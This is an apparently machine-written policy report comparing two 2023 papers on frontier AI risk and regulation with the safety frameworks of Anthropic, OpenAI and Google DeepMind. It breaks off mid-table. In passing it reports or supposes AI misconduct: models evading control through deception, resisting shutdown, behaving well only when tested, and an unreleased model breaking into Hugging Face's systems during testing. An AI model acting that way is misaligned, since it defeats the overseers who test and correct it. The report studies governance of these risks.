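# What the 2023 frontier AI papers asked of regulators and what the AI companies' own safety frameworks delivered

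## The two papers, the three frameworks and the question

A frontier AI safety framework is an AI company's own published policy for how it tests its most capable models for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. Three leading AI developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, voluntarily adopted the earliest of these frameworks between September 2023 and May 2024.

Shortly before, employees of the same companies had helped write two papers on the same risks. In the later paper, on regulation, the authors called self-regulation a useful first step but thought it unlikely to protect the public well enough without government. The companies then regulated themselves. Whether their frameworks took the place of binding rules, which a legislature or public authority sets and can punish a company for breaking, depends on what "took the place of" means.

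### Who wrote the papers

The evaluation paper, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023), proposed that developers test their models for abilities that could cause extreme harm, and that the results guide decisions about training, release and security. Of its 21 authors, ten worked at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI (Jade Leung and Daniel Kokotajlo) and one at Anthropic (Jack Clark). The other eight came from universities and research organisations, including the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a policy institute.

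*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) followed in July. It had 24 authors, including three from OpenAI (Leung again, with Cullen O'Keefe and Miles Brundage), two from Google DeepMind and one from Microsoft. Gillian Hadfield listed both OpenAI and the University of Toronto as affiliations. The rest came mostly from think tanks and universities, with two from a law firm. Nobody from Anthropic was an author, although the acknowledgements thank Clark for his comments. Seven people worked on both papers.

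These names hardly bind the companies. Anderljung and colleagues stated that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim in the paper or endorsement by anyone's employer. They also defined authorship broadly, so that detailed feedback or taking part in a workshop on a draft could count as a contribution. The paper is therefore good evidence of what some of the companies' policy researchers were willing to discuss in public in 2023, but it is not evidence that OpenAI or Google DeepMind favoured licensing. A company whose framework later fell short of the paper did not break a promise by that fact alone.

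The papers also differ on the role of government. Shevlane and colleagues wrote about tests that could feed into "company policies or regulations", and mostly left open which of the two it should be. Anderljung and colleagues expected that governments would have to be involved, both to create standards and to make companies comply with them. A voluntary framework could therefore do much of what the evaluation paper proposed without any law, but even a well-written one could not do what the regulation paper proposed.

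### The main terms

Anderljung and colleagues define a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that could have dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model, in turn, is one that a developer trains on broad data and that people can adapt to many different tasks. The large language models behind chatbots are the familiar example. As possible dangerous capabilities the authors list:

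- enabling a non-expert to design and make a biological or chemical weapon;
- producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader;
- offensive hacking that could cause catastrophic harm;
- evading human control through deception.

The definition covers models that *could* have such abilities, because many precautions have to start before anyone knows whether a model has them. It leaves out narrow systems, such as a program that searches for toxic molecules, which "Frontier AI Regulation" says more targeted rules should cover. As a first way of identifying frontier models, the paper suggests looking at those trained with a very large amount of computation. It acknowledges that its wording is too imprecise for a legal definition.

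A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could do something that enables severe harm. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, testers check whether a model gives a "novice", someone with only a basic technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what that person could have done with the tools of 2021. Shevlane and colleagues paired such tests with alignment evaluations, which examine whether a model tends to use its abilities harmfully, for example by resisting being shut down or by pursuing goals that neither its developer nor its user gave it. Anderljung and colleagues wrote of assessing a model's "controllability" instead. A model may be able to plan a cyberattack but show no inclination to launch one, so Shevlane and colleagues advised developers to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities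 would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misused it or that it misbehaved.

The thresholds for "extreme" and "severe" harm are close but not the same. Shevlane and colleagues used "extreme" for damage such as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in losses, or comparable disruption of the social and political order. OpenAI counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Both thresholds exclude most of what people complain about in everyday AI products, such as bias or bad advice.

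A licence is a government permission that a developer must hold before it deploys a frontier model or, in a stricter version, before it trains one. The developer has to wait for approval, whereas a supervisory authority without licensing powers finds and punishes breaches of a standard after they happen. Anderljung and colleagues presented licensing and supervision without licensing as options, and warned against overregulating and against moving too slowly.

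The frameworks share a basic design. The company names capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require stronger safeguards, and tests its models against them. The safeguards include filters on what users can ask for, monitoring, and better protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies with published policies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. This report focuses mainly on three frameworks because they are the oldest and because the companies that own them employed people who helped write the 2023 papers.

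### From the White House to Seoul

Governments acted in the months between the papers and the frameworks, but at first they obtained only promises. In July 2023, the month of the regulation paper, the White House announced voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Among other things, the companies agreed to carry out internal and external security testing before release, invest in cybersecurity, watermark AI-generated content and report publicly what their models can and cannot do. A commentary on the World Economic Forum's *How can we best navigate the frontier of AI regulation?* (2023) objected that very little could be done about a company that failed to follow through, and added that many of the safeguards already appeared in the companies' own documents. But it also took the announcement as a sign that an executive order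 and legislation would follow, and expressed hope that it would lead to binding obligations. So before any of the three frameworks existed, voluntary commitments had already been interpreted both as an empty gesture and as a first step toward law.

Anthropic adopted the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each would need, and Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

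That autumn the British government, preparing to host an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November, asked leading companies to publish their safety policies. In an update written for the summit, OpenAI described a planned Preparedness Framework, with a new team to run it and a "spectrum of actions" against catastrophic outcomes. OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) on 18 December, calling it a living document on how the company would track, evaluate, forecast and protect against catastrophic risks from increasingly powerful models.

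Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, becoming the third frontier AI company to have one, according to the newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Days later, at the AI summit in Seoul, a larger group of companies promised governments that they would publish similar frameworks. Before the next summit, in Paris, OpenAI (2025) reported on its progress with the Bletchley and Seoul commitments. The report's section on managing frontier risk opened with the Preparedness Framework of December 2023, so OpenAI was citing a policy it had written before Seoul as evidence that it was keeping a promise made there.

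Anthropic published its safety framework before the Bletchley summit, and Google DeepMind published its own just before the Seoul summit. This timing is consistent with governments prompting the companies by setting deadlines, but equally consistent with governments adopting as their request something the companies had already prepared.

### The versions in force

All three companies have since revised their frameworks, at very different rates.

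| Company | Framework | First version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0, 19 September 2023 | 3.4, 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Beta, 18 December 2023 | 2, 15 April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0, 17 May 2024 | 3.1, 17 April 2026 |

Anthropic has changed its policy most often. Its version history (Anthropic, 2026) lists small amendments through 2025, then version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, which the company calls a comprehensive rewrite. That version introduced Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out detailed safety goals, and Risk Reports, which quantify risk across the company's deployed models. Four more updates followed within five months, the last of them version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic (2026) still called the policy a "voluntary framework" when it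 announced the rewrite.

Google DeepMind's overview page, *The Frontier Safety Framework*, lists four versions of the framework. In the newest, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company raised its security standard for misuse risks and added a governance section, which is thin, according to the newsletter analysis.

OpenAI's position is less settled. Version 2 of its framework reduced the thresholds to two levels, "High" and "Critical", and removed persuasion risks (OpenAI, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). On 18 August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the document. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, attributes the rewrite to the company's finding that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and to an incident in which an unreleased model, during testing, broke into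 the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The old framework still applied in the meantime. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, designated Astra as Critical under that framework and still linked to the April 2025 announcement. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices for training runs. OpenAI does not appear to have published a successor since, so version 2 is best treated as the one in force in late 2026.

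These revisions complicate any comparison. The 2023 papers have not changed, but each company can rewrite its framework when it chooses. A claim that "the frameworks" contain some measure therefore needs a date, because it may be true of one version and not the next.

### Three meanings of "substituted"

Someone who argues that the frameworks substituted for regulation may mean that they contain the same measures. We can test this by checking the companies' documents for each proposal in the two papers: risk assessment before release, outside scrutiny (testing or review by people who do not work for the developer), rules that tie deployment to risk, and monitoring afterwards. A framework could include most of these measures and still lack what makes a rule binding. At OpenAI, for instance, every step of the decision on safeguards takes place inside the company. A Safety Advisory Group recommends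 safeguards, the company's leadership may accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

The phrase may also mean displacement, the claim that the frameworks made binding rules less likely, later or weaker than they would otherwise have been. Displacement concerns how legislators behaved and does not depend on the quality of the frameworks. A legislature that wanted to be satisfied might have accepted a poor framework, while an excellent one might have had no effect on a legislature that had already made up its mind, in either direction.

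Finally, the frameworks may have served as drafts for later law, standing in for regulation only until legislators wrote parts of them into statute. GovAI takes this view, calling them a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. GovAI is not a detached observer, since it was Anderljung's institute when the regulation paper appeared, but a company document also gives the view some support. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with the Californian and European requirements, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the new framework's foundation. The new document shows that the company's practices overlap with the law, but not which shaped the other.

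Displacement and drafting can both have happened, so evidence for one need not count against the other. If legislators copied the companies' frameworks into law and for that reason never seriously considered licences, then the frameworks led to some law sooner but displaced a stronger kind. Much of the disagreement about the frameworks depends on whether people compare the current law with no law at all or with the licensing regime that Anderljung and colleagues discussed.

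The evidence on whether the frameworks contain the same measures as the papers, and whether those measures work in practice, comes from the texts of both, studies that score the frameworks, and the record of what the companies did when a threshold came into play. The legislative record provides evidence on displacement and drafting, but what legislators would have done without the frameworks can only be inferred, partly from theories of self-regulation and the companies' public positions.

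## What the 2023 papers asked for

The two papers recommended some measures outright, offered others as options, and mentioned others only as something a regulator might one day require. These differences matter when comparing the papers with the companies' frameworks. For example, a framework that includes no government approval lacks something that the regulation paper discussed but did not recommend for 2023 models.

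"Frontier AI Regulation" starts from three problems. First, developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and users keep finding abilities after release, sometimes simply by telling a model to reason step by step. Second, people who set out to defeat a model's safeguards have sometimes succeeded. Third, models spread quickly. In February 2023 Meta announced its language model LLaMA and let researchers apply for the weights; within a week users had posted them on several websites, in breach of the terms. The paper concludes that rules for particular sectors, such as law enforcement or critical infrastructure, would miss some of the most severe risks, and that regulation would have to cover a model's development as well as its release and later changes to it.

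### The eight measures

"Frontier AI Regulation" proposed three "building blocks" for governments: a process for writing safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, and ways to make developers comply. It also proposed four initial safety standards for developers. The compliance block includes two binding options: supervision with penalties, and licensing. Counting these separately gives eight measures. The table sets the nearest request in the evaluation paper beside each one.

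| No. | Measure | Who has to act | Standing in the regulation paper | Nearest request in the evaluation paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety standards that many parties write together | Policymakers start the process; developers, researchers and consumer representatives join | Recommended, with urgency | Developers should take part in standard-setting |
| 2 | Registration, reporting and whistleblower protection | Governments set the duties; developers supply the information | Recommended as a goal, with a choice of tools | Policymakers could set up formal reporting of evaluation results |
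| 3 | A supervisory authority with penalties | Legislators create it; the authority enforces | Discussed as an option | Policymakers could write evaluations into regulation |
| 4 | A licence to deploy, and perhaps to develop | Government grants it; developers must qualify | Discussed, for the highest-risk activities only | An auditor or regulator might have to approve risky training runs |
| 5 | Risk assessment from evaluations before deployment | Developers | Recommended | The central proposal |
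| 6 | Outside scrutiny | Developers give access; outside experts test and audit | Recommended | Policymakers could make external audits compulsory |
| 7 | Deployment rules tied to assessed risk, including no deployment | Developers, under a standard protocol | Recommended, with four risk tiers as an example | Regulation could state that models posing extreme risks should not go into use |
| 8 | Monitoring and reassessment after release | Developers | Recommended, with a three-month interval as an example | Developers should keep reviewing deployed models |

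A voluntary framework could cover measures 5 to 8, the last four rows, in full, because a company can do everything in them without any change in the law. It could cover the other four only in part. A company can help to write standards and publish information voluntarily, but it cannot fine itself or issue itself a licence, and only a law can give a regulator the right to demand that information.

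### Standards and information

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) said that standards for safely developing the most advanced models were only beginning to appear, and that the field lacked a robust and comprehensive set of tests for dangerous capabilities. It called for policymakers to start and sustain work on these standards and tests, involving at least AI ethics and safety experts, AI researchers, academics and consumer representatives. Governments could speed up this work by funding research, offering computing resources to academics and changing their purchasing requirements for high-stakes systems.

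Under this plan, AI companies could work with academics and civil society groups to try out safety practices, which might then become best practices, national and international standards, and eventually legal requirements. A company that published a framework in late 2023 was therefore taking a first step in the plan. The later steps depended on standards bodies and legislatures, so the texts of the frameworks cannot show whether those steps followed.

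The authors described four complementary ways to give regulators a view of what developers were doing:

- a scheme through which companies disclose information voluntarily;
- compulsory disclosure, much as the US Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires companies to file annual and quarterly financial reports;
- audits of developers, by the regulator or by third parties;
- protection for whistleblowers who take safety-critical information to the authorities.

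The 2023 papers urged governments to step up now the efforts already under way to gather information about frontier AI. They described information gathered by private bodies as valuable but no substitute for what regulators gather themselves. To reduce the risk of leaks, they advised regulators to collect only what they clearly needed and to show it to few people.

### Self-regulation, penalties and licences

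Governments could try to secure compliance by encouraging self-regulation, for instance by supporting industry bodies that assess whether companies meet a standard. *Frontier AI Regulation* expected such schemes to help, partly because they often become the basis for formal rules. The European Union's product-safety laws, for example, have relied on standards for technical detail since the 1980s. But the paper predicted that self-regulation alone would likely be insufficient for frontier models, and probably for the most advanced foundation models of 2023 as well. The companies' later conduct is a better test of this prediction than any evidence available at the time.

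A stricter approach would legally require developers to follow safety standards and give a supervisory authority the power to enforce them. The authority could publish its decisions against companies, impose fines and, in the worst cases, shut a company out of the market. The paper's example of such a case is a company that repeatedly releases models that could significantly help cybercriminals, contributes to billions of dollars in damage and ignores a regulator's explicit instructions. The authority might also need powers to request information, inspect sites and require audits. The paper does not specify which agency should take on this role.

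Under the licensing option, a developer would have to show that it meets a set of safety standards to get a licence for wide deployment, and would have to continue meeting them to keep it. The authors compared this with medicines, which companies can sell only after proper testing.

"Frontier AI Regulation" also considered requiring a licence for development, because thieves can steal a model before its release, and developers often use a model internally or let small groups test it long before the public sees it. Some models may never go on general release because the developer uses them to create other products. To obtain a development licence, a company might have to secure its models against theft, keep a register of risks and safety incidents, and assess the risks of a training run before starting it. Such licences are rarer than licences to sell, but the paper cites precedents in the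 United States. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and most people who possess certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register with the government and submit to inspections.

"Frontier AI Regulation" describes licensing as justified only for the highest-risk AI activities, where evidence suggests a potential for large-scale harm and other regulatory approaches appear inadequate. It warns that licensing the systems of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risks, and it says that no broadly capable model to date appeared to have sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Licensing "may become warranted" if models begin to pose risks above a high threshold of severity. By the paper's own standard, licensing was not yet justified when the first company frameworks appeared, so the 2023 frameworks cannot be faulted for standing in for a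 licence.

OpenAI has since designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, which is at least some evidence of one of those conditions, a potential for large-scale harm. Whether the remaining condition, that other approaches appear inadequate, is met depends largely on how well the frameworks and the newer laws have worked.

Others went further than the paper did at the time. A footnote to its section on licensing quotes Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, as saying that "we need a licensing regime". It also cites a January 2022 poll in which 52 per cent of Americans supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, and a later survey that put support at 70 per cent.

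In January 2024 Anderljung and colleagues published a follow-up article on the website Lawfare, which only two of the paper's 24 authors signed. They still listed licensing, for deployment and potentially for development, among the things government intervention "may involve". They were somewhat more pessimistic about self-regulation than before. They called it very unlikely to provide sufficient protection, especially as models became more capable and competition grew, and cited the recent turmoil on OpenAI's board as a sign of its shortcomings. They also wrote that American law left it unclear how the government could stop a company from releasing a model with significantly dangerous capabilities and inadequate safeguards, even if the Department of Commerce learned of the release beforehand.

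The article also suggested that regulators might need to require a "safety case" for the riskiest systems, in which the company has to demonstrate that its system does not pose unacceptable risks and the regulator probes the evidence. It rejected the reverse arrangement, in which a model may go ahead unless the regulator proves it unsafe, because the risks are high and industry has far more technical expertise than any regulator. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the company, whereas a licence leaves partly open who carries it.

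### What developers would have to do

The four safety standards for developers are more specific than the proposals for enforcement. The first is a risk assessment covering what dangerous capabilities a model has or could have and how controllable it is, meaning how reliably it does what its developer or user intends. Developers should test for dangerous capabilities during training and right after it. The paper adds that the assessment should compare the world with and without the model. For example, if anyone can already find instructions for a certain weapon, a model that repeats them adds little risk.

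"Frontier AI Regulation" called for third parties to audit the developer's risk assessments and for expert "red-teamers", who deliberately try to make a model misbehave, to test the model itself. Some of these experts could come from government agencies. The paper described this outside scrutiny as most important before deployment and listed several conditions for doing it well.

The results should then determine whether and how the developer releases the model. As an example of how this could work, the authors described four tiers:

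| Assessed risk to public safety | What the developer does | The authors' example |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | Faces no extra restrictions from frontier AI rules | A chatbot that answers primary-school and some secondary-school questions about biology |
| No severe risk found, but notable uncertainty | Limits the transfer of weights to high-risk parties and monitors carefully; after perhaps 12 months without clear evidence of severe risk, the model could move to the tier above | An assistant that reads and synthesises scientific literature as well as a person but has no novel insights |
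| Some severe risks, but also safe uses | Applies the best available safeguards, such as identity checks on customers, limits on further training and bans on certain uses | An assistant that helps to create vaccines but could also predict how a pathogen might escape them |
| Severe risks that the developer cannot reduce with enough confidence | Does not deploy the model, protects it from theft and considers deleting it | An assistant that can design a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 and order its manufacture by itself |

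In the highest tier, even further experiments could need a regulator's approval. The paper presents the tiers as an illustration and says a real scheme would probably need more nuance, including fair procedures for deciding where a model belongs. The scheme is still useful for assessing the companies' frameworks because its top tier calls for withholding the model, while their capability thresholds mostly lead to stronger safeguards.

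The paper suggested that developers repeat a lightweight risk assessment regularly after release, for example every three months, and also before any large update. It also said they should collect incident reports, tighten the safeguards if a model moves to a higher tier, and keep the technical and legal ability to withdraw a model quickly. These steps work only while the developer controls access to the model. Developers cannot take back weights that users have copied, so the paper advised against openly releasing frontier models until doing so appears sufficiently safe.

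*Frontier AI Regulation* also lists further practices that might suit frontier models in particular. Developers could avoid large jumps in training computation from one model to the next, use the best available techniques for aligning a model with its developer's intentions, set up an internal audit function, and adopt state-of-the-art security. Security is therefore not among the eight measures, although protecting model weights takes up much of the companies' frameworks. On security, the frameworks are more detailed than the standards the paper put first.

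To show that experts already accepted much of this, the authors cited a survey. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, sent 50 statements to 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and received 51 replies. The statements concerned what "AGI labs" should do, meaning companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The regulation paper gives these shares of respondents who somewhat or strongly agreed:

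- 98 per cent on risk assessments before deployment, dangerous-capability evaluations, third-party audits of models, red-teaming and close monitoring of deployed systems;
- 97 per cent on continuing to evaluate models after deployment;
- 94 per cent on risk assessments before training, and on increasing outside scrutiny in proportion to a model's capabilities;
- 93 per cent on pausing development if a developer detects sufficiently dangerous capabilities;
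- 87 per cent on third-party audits of a company's governance;
- 84 per cent on giving independent researchers access to deployed models.

The agreement is striking, but the sample was small and the researchers picked whom to ask. Anderljung was one of those researchers, so the survey is not entirely independent. With 51 respondents, one person is about two percentage points, and the gap between the highest and lowest figures is roughly seven people. More importantly for the comparison with the frameworks, the experts were judging what companies should do, and someone could agree with every statement and still oppose a law requiring any of it. The survey therefore supports measures 5 to 8 as good practice, but it cannot show support for a supervisory authority or a licence.

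### Which models the rules would cover

A binding rule needs a clear boundary, and in an appendix "Frontier AI Regulation" considered setting one by the amount of computation used in training. Its example was 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. The paper estimated that this much computation would cost close to $100 million or more, and that perhaps no model had yet used so much. A developer can calculate the figure before training starts, and a company that can afford such a run can presumably also afford to comply with the rules. The paper also suggested a blanket exemption below the threshold, so that small and academic developers would know the rules did not apply to them.

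They made no definite recommendation, however. Algorithms improve, so the same amount of computation produces a more capable model each year, and a fixed threshold would miss a growing number of capable models. One remedy would be to lower the threshold as newer models do better on standard tests, which would come close to counting effective compute (training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms). Somebody could also take an openly released model from just below the threshold and train it further until it crossed the threshold. Some of them preferred to cover any development that aims at novel and broad capabilities, so that nobody would have to judge in advance whether a model might be dangerous. Governments nonetheless soon adopted computation thresholds. The US executive order of October 2023 used 10^26 operations for its reporting duties, as Anderljung and colleagues noted,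 and the draft EU AI Act used 10^25.

The paper acknowledged several ways its proposals could go wrong. Compliance costs could slow useful innovation, and companies might move to countries with looser rules. Licensing could concentrate power in the few companies that held a licence, and governments could abuse their new powers. Because regulators would depend on the expertise of the companies they oversaw, there was also a risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. That concern applies to the paper itself, since several of its authors worked for companies that its rules would bind. The paper advised governments to seek detailed input from academia and civil society before implementing any of the proposals.

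### What the evaluation paper asked of companies and governments

Shevlane and colleagues ended with four requests to developers and four to policymakers. The requests to developers are firmer. Developers "should" act, because they have the models and the expertise and are the most likely to create an extremely risky system by accident, while policymakers "should consider" building up the necessary institutions and "could" take certain steps to do so.

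Developers should:

- invest in research on evaluations for extreme risks;
- craft internal policies for conducting these evaluations, reporting the results and responding to them;
- support outside research, for instance by giving access to their models;
- educate policymakers and take part in discussions about standards.

Policymakers could:

- track dangerous capabilities and progress on alignment, perhaps through a formal reporting process;
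- invest in organisations that carry out external evaluations, and bring the people involved together;
- make external audits compulsory for highly capable general-purpose models, including audits of the developer's risk assessments;
- build evaluations for extreme risks into the regulation of deployment, and make clear that models posing such risks should not go into use.

The body of the paper proposed that a developer should delay a planned training run, or pause one under way, if evaluation results are worrying enough. It advised companies not to promise customers or investors a release date, so that they would remain free to stop. It said that "in mature governance regimes" a potentially risky training run could need approval from an external auditor or a regulator. This resembles a development licence, although it applies to a single run and a private auditor might grant it. The paper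 also suggested that industry standards or regulation could set a minimum period for testing before deployment, including the time that outside researchers and auditors have with the model. An unsafe release might trigger an external audit of how the company had decided on it.

Shevlane and colleagues acknowledged that evaluations can miss dangers. Testers cannot foresee every way a model might cause harm, some abilities are discovered only months after release, and a model that can tell when it is being tested might behave well on purpose. People may also trust the results too much and deploy a risky model. Sharing results could do harm as well, since a company that learns of a rival's progress may rush its own release. These problems weaken any scheme that ties release to assessed risk, whether voluntary or imposed by a regulator, because a dangerous model that wrongly passes its tests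 would be placed in too low a risk tier.

Of the papers' requests, the companies most clearly met the one for internal policies. All three had published a framework within a year of the evaluation paper. The frameworks do what the paper asked, though the dates do not prove that it prompted them. They carry out part of the experts' advice, so they are not simply a way around it. The same experts also asked governments to consider compulsory audits alongside the frameworks.

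In their follow-up article, Anderljung and colleagues took a similar view of the first two frameworks, citing Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's beta version as attempts by companies to work out for themselves which risks are unacceptable. They wanted companies to begin adopting safety standards without waiting for the law, but thought governments, outside experts and the people affected would ultimately have to help decide how much risk to accept.

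## Who may stop a model under a licence and under the frameworks

All three companies have a written procedure for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, and a licensing authority would need one too. A company's procedure and the authority's could use the same tests and require the same safeguards. They would differ mainly in who judges the results, whether the developer has to wait for that judgement, and who can change the rules afterwards.

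### What a licence would change

Under the deployment licence that Anderljung and colleagues discussed, a public authority rather than the developer would judge before release whether the developer met the safety standards. A development licence would move that judgement earlier, to the training run. Either licence could cover the activity, in which case every new model would need approval, or the company, which might then release several models without seeking approval again.

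If the authority refused a licence, the model would stay off the market. The authority could also revoke the licence of a developer that broke the standards, as European financial supervisors can do with banks. The paper also pointed to penalties for individuals, such as those in the United States, where the Securities and Exchange Commission can bar people from serving as directors or officers of listed companies and insider trading can lead to a criminal sentence. The frameworks contain no comparable penalties, although some newer laws attach duties to the frameworks.

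A supervisory authority without licensing powers could impose many of the same penalties, but only after a breach. This may be enough where harm builds up slowly, but if a model helps people make weapons, the damage could happen before the authority imposes a fine.

Neither option determines how strict the decision would be. A poorly staffed authority might approve a model that a cautious company would have held back, but the decision would no longer rest with the party that profits from the release.

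The evaluation paper focused more on what a developer could do alone, and most of its proposals leave the decision with the company. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that a developer with worrying test results could study why the dangerous ability emerged, change the model's architecture, data or training tasks, or train a smaller model than planned. They warned that such changes should fix the underlying problem and not just improve the test score. They also wanted developers to be able to end a deployment at any time.

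### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy had a stopping rule that covered training as well as release. Anthropic (2023) presented the policy as a public commitment on catastrophic risks, meaning large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and placed its own models of the time at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with sources such as search engines and textbooks, or if it showed low-level autonomous abilities. Anthropic left the higher levels undefined but promised to write the ASL-4 measures before its models reached ASL-3.

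Anthropic wrote in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which describes the same system, that the levels "implicitly" required it to pause training more powerful models if its scaling outstripped its ability to comply with the safety procedures. The pause would be temporary, and Anthropic hoped that the prospect of one would push its staff to build safeguards faster.

Anthropic kept this promise through 2024 and 2025. Anthropic opened version 2.0 by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) used the same words. But the company changed what would set off the promise and what would satisfy it. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records the main steps:

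- In October 2024, a model's ability to replicate and adapt on its own stopped being an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards. It became a "checkpoint" that would lead to more testing.
- In the same version, Anthropic replaced its detailed list of ASL-3 safeguards with a description of the results they had to achieve.
- In March 2025, it dropped the promise to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below.
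- In May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders whom a state had compromised, from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand.

Anthropic gave a technical reason for each change. For the last change, it argued that the main danger at ASL-3 came from large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a technique for defeating a model's restrictions) than through theft by an employee. This is reasonable, but Anthropic narrowed the requirement just as it began to apply, in the same month that the company first activated ASL-3 safeguards.

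Version 3.0, of February 2026, removed the general promise. Anthropic gave three reasons in its announcement. First, the thresholds were far more ambiguous than the company had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results and finished only after more powerful models had appeared. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for the highest levels. Anthropic cited a RAND report that found that security able to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

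Anthropic wrote that it could have kept the old structure by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 in ways that made compliance easy, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

### The collective-action argument

The introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) sets out the broader argument behind these reasons. The overall risk from AI depends on what several developers do. If one pauses to build safeguards while the others carry on without strong ones, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

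The argument against pausing alone depends on how close the competitors are. A developer with a long lead can pause without letting a competitor overtake it, and Anthropic's current text makes an exception for this case. The argument also assumes that a pause would not influence anyone else. Anthropic originally assumed nearly the opposite, hoping that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other developers to act. A company that says in advance that it may continue if others do gives them less reason to stop. But a promise that a company would abandon under pressure does little good, and others may wrongly rely on it.

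If the collective-action argument is right, it also supports binding rules, because only a rule that covers every developer removes the disadvantage of stopping first. Anthropic accepts much of this, writing that the best way to implement its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all relevant frontier developers and judge their safety arguments. This is close to the regulation paper's expectation that companies would not provide enough protection by themselves.

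Critics could object that Anthropic had presented the earlier promise as unconditional. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which an Anthropic insider posted in a personal capacity on the day of the change, anticipated this objection. It said that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, and that earlier versions had warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But it also admitted that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast".

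Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent measures, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate. The promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards was in the first sentence of the document, but this exception was in a footnote, so a reader of the summary would have missed it.

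The 2026 revision therefore made an old exception more visible and also reversed the default. The earlier policy required Anthropic to stop when its safeguards were inadequate, unless a competitor's conduct gave it grounds to continue. Anthropic may now continue unless particular circumstances require it to stop.

### Anthropic's current text

Version 3.4 has a table with three columns. The first lists four thresholds:

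- helping people with basic technical backgrounds to produce known kinds of chemical or biological weapons;
- replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones;
- having enough access and autonomy inside an organisation to carry out damaging sabotage;
- automating or dramatically accelerating research in important fields, including AI itself.

The second column gives Anthropic's own plans, and the third gives what it thinks the whole industry should do.

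The gap between the two columns widens as models become more capable. For known weapons, Anthropic expects to meet its industry-wide recommendation continuously but does not guarantee this. For automated research, the recommendation is far more demanding. A developer should make a strong argument that even users backed by a leading state could not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. The developer should also have controls that its own chief executive cannot bypass. Anthropic's plans at this level include researching unusually strong security, keeping detailed logs of its internal AI development and publishing reports, but it says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about the safety of AI this advanced.

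Appendix A contains what remains of the pause commitment. It covers three situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon develop one | Require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay development and deployment until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
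| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay development and deployment until it can |
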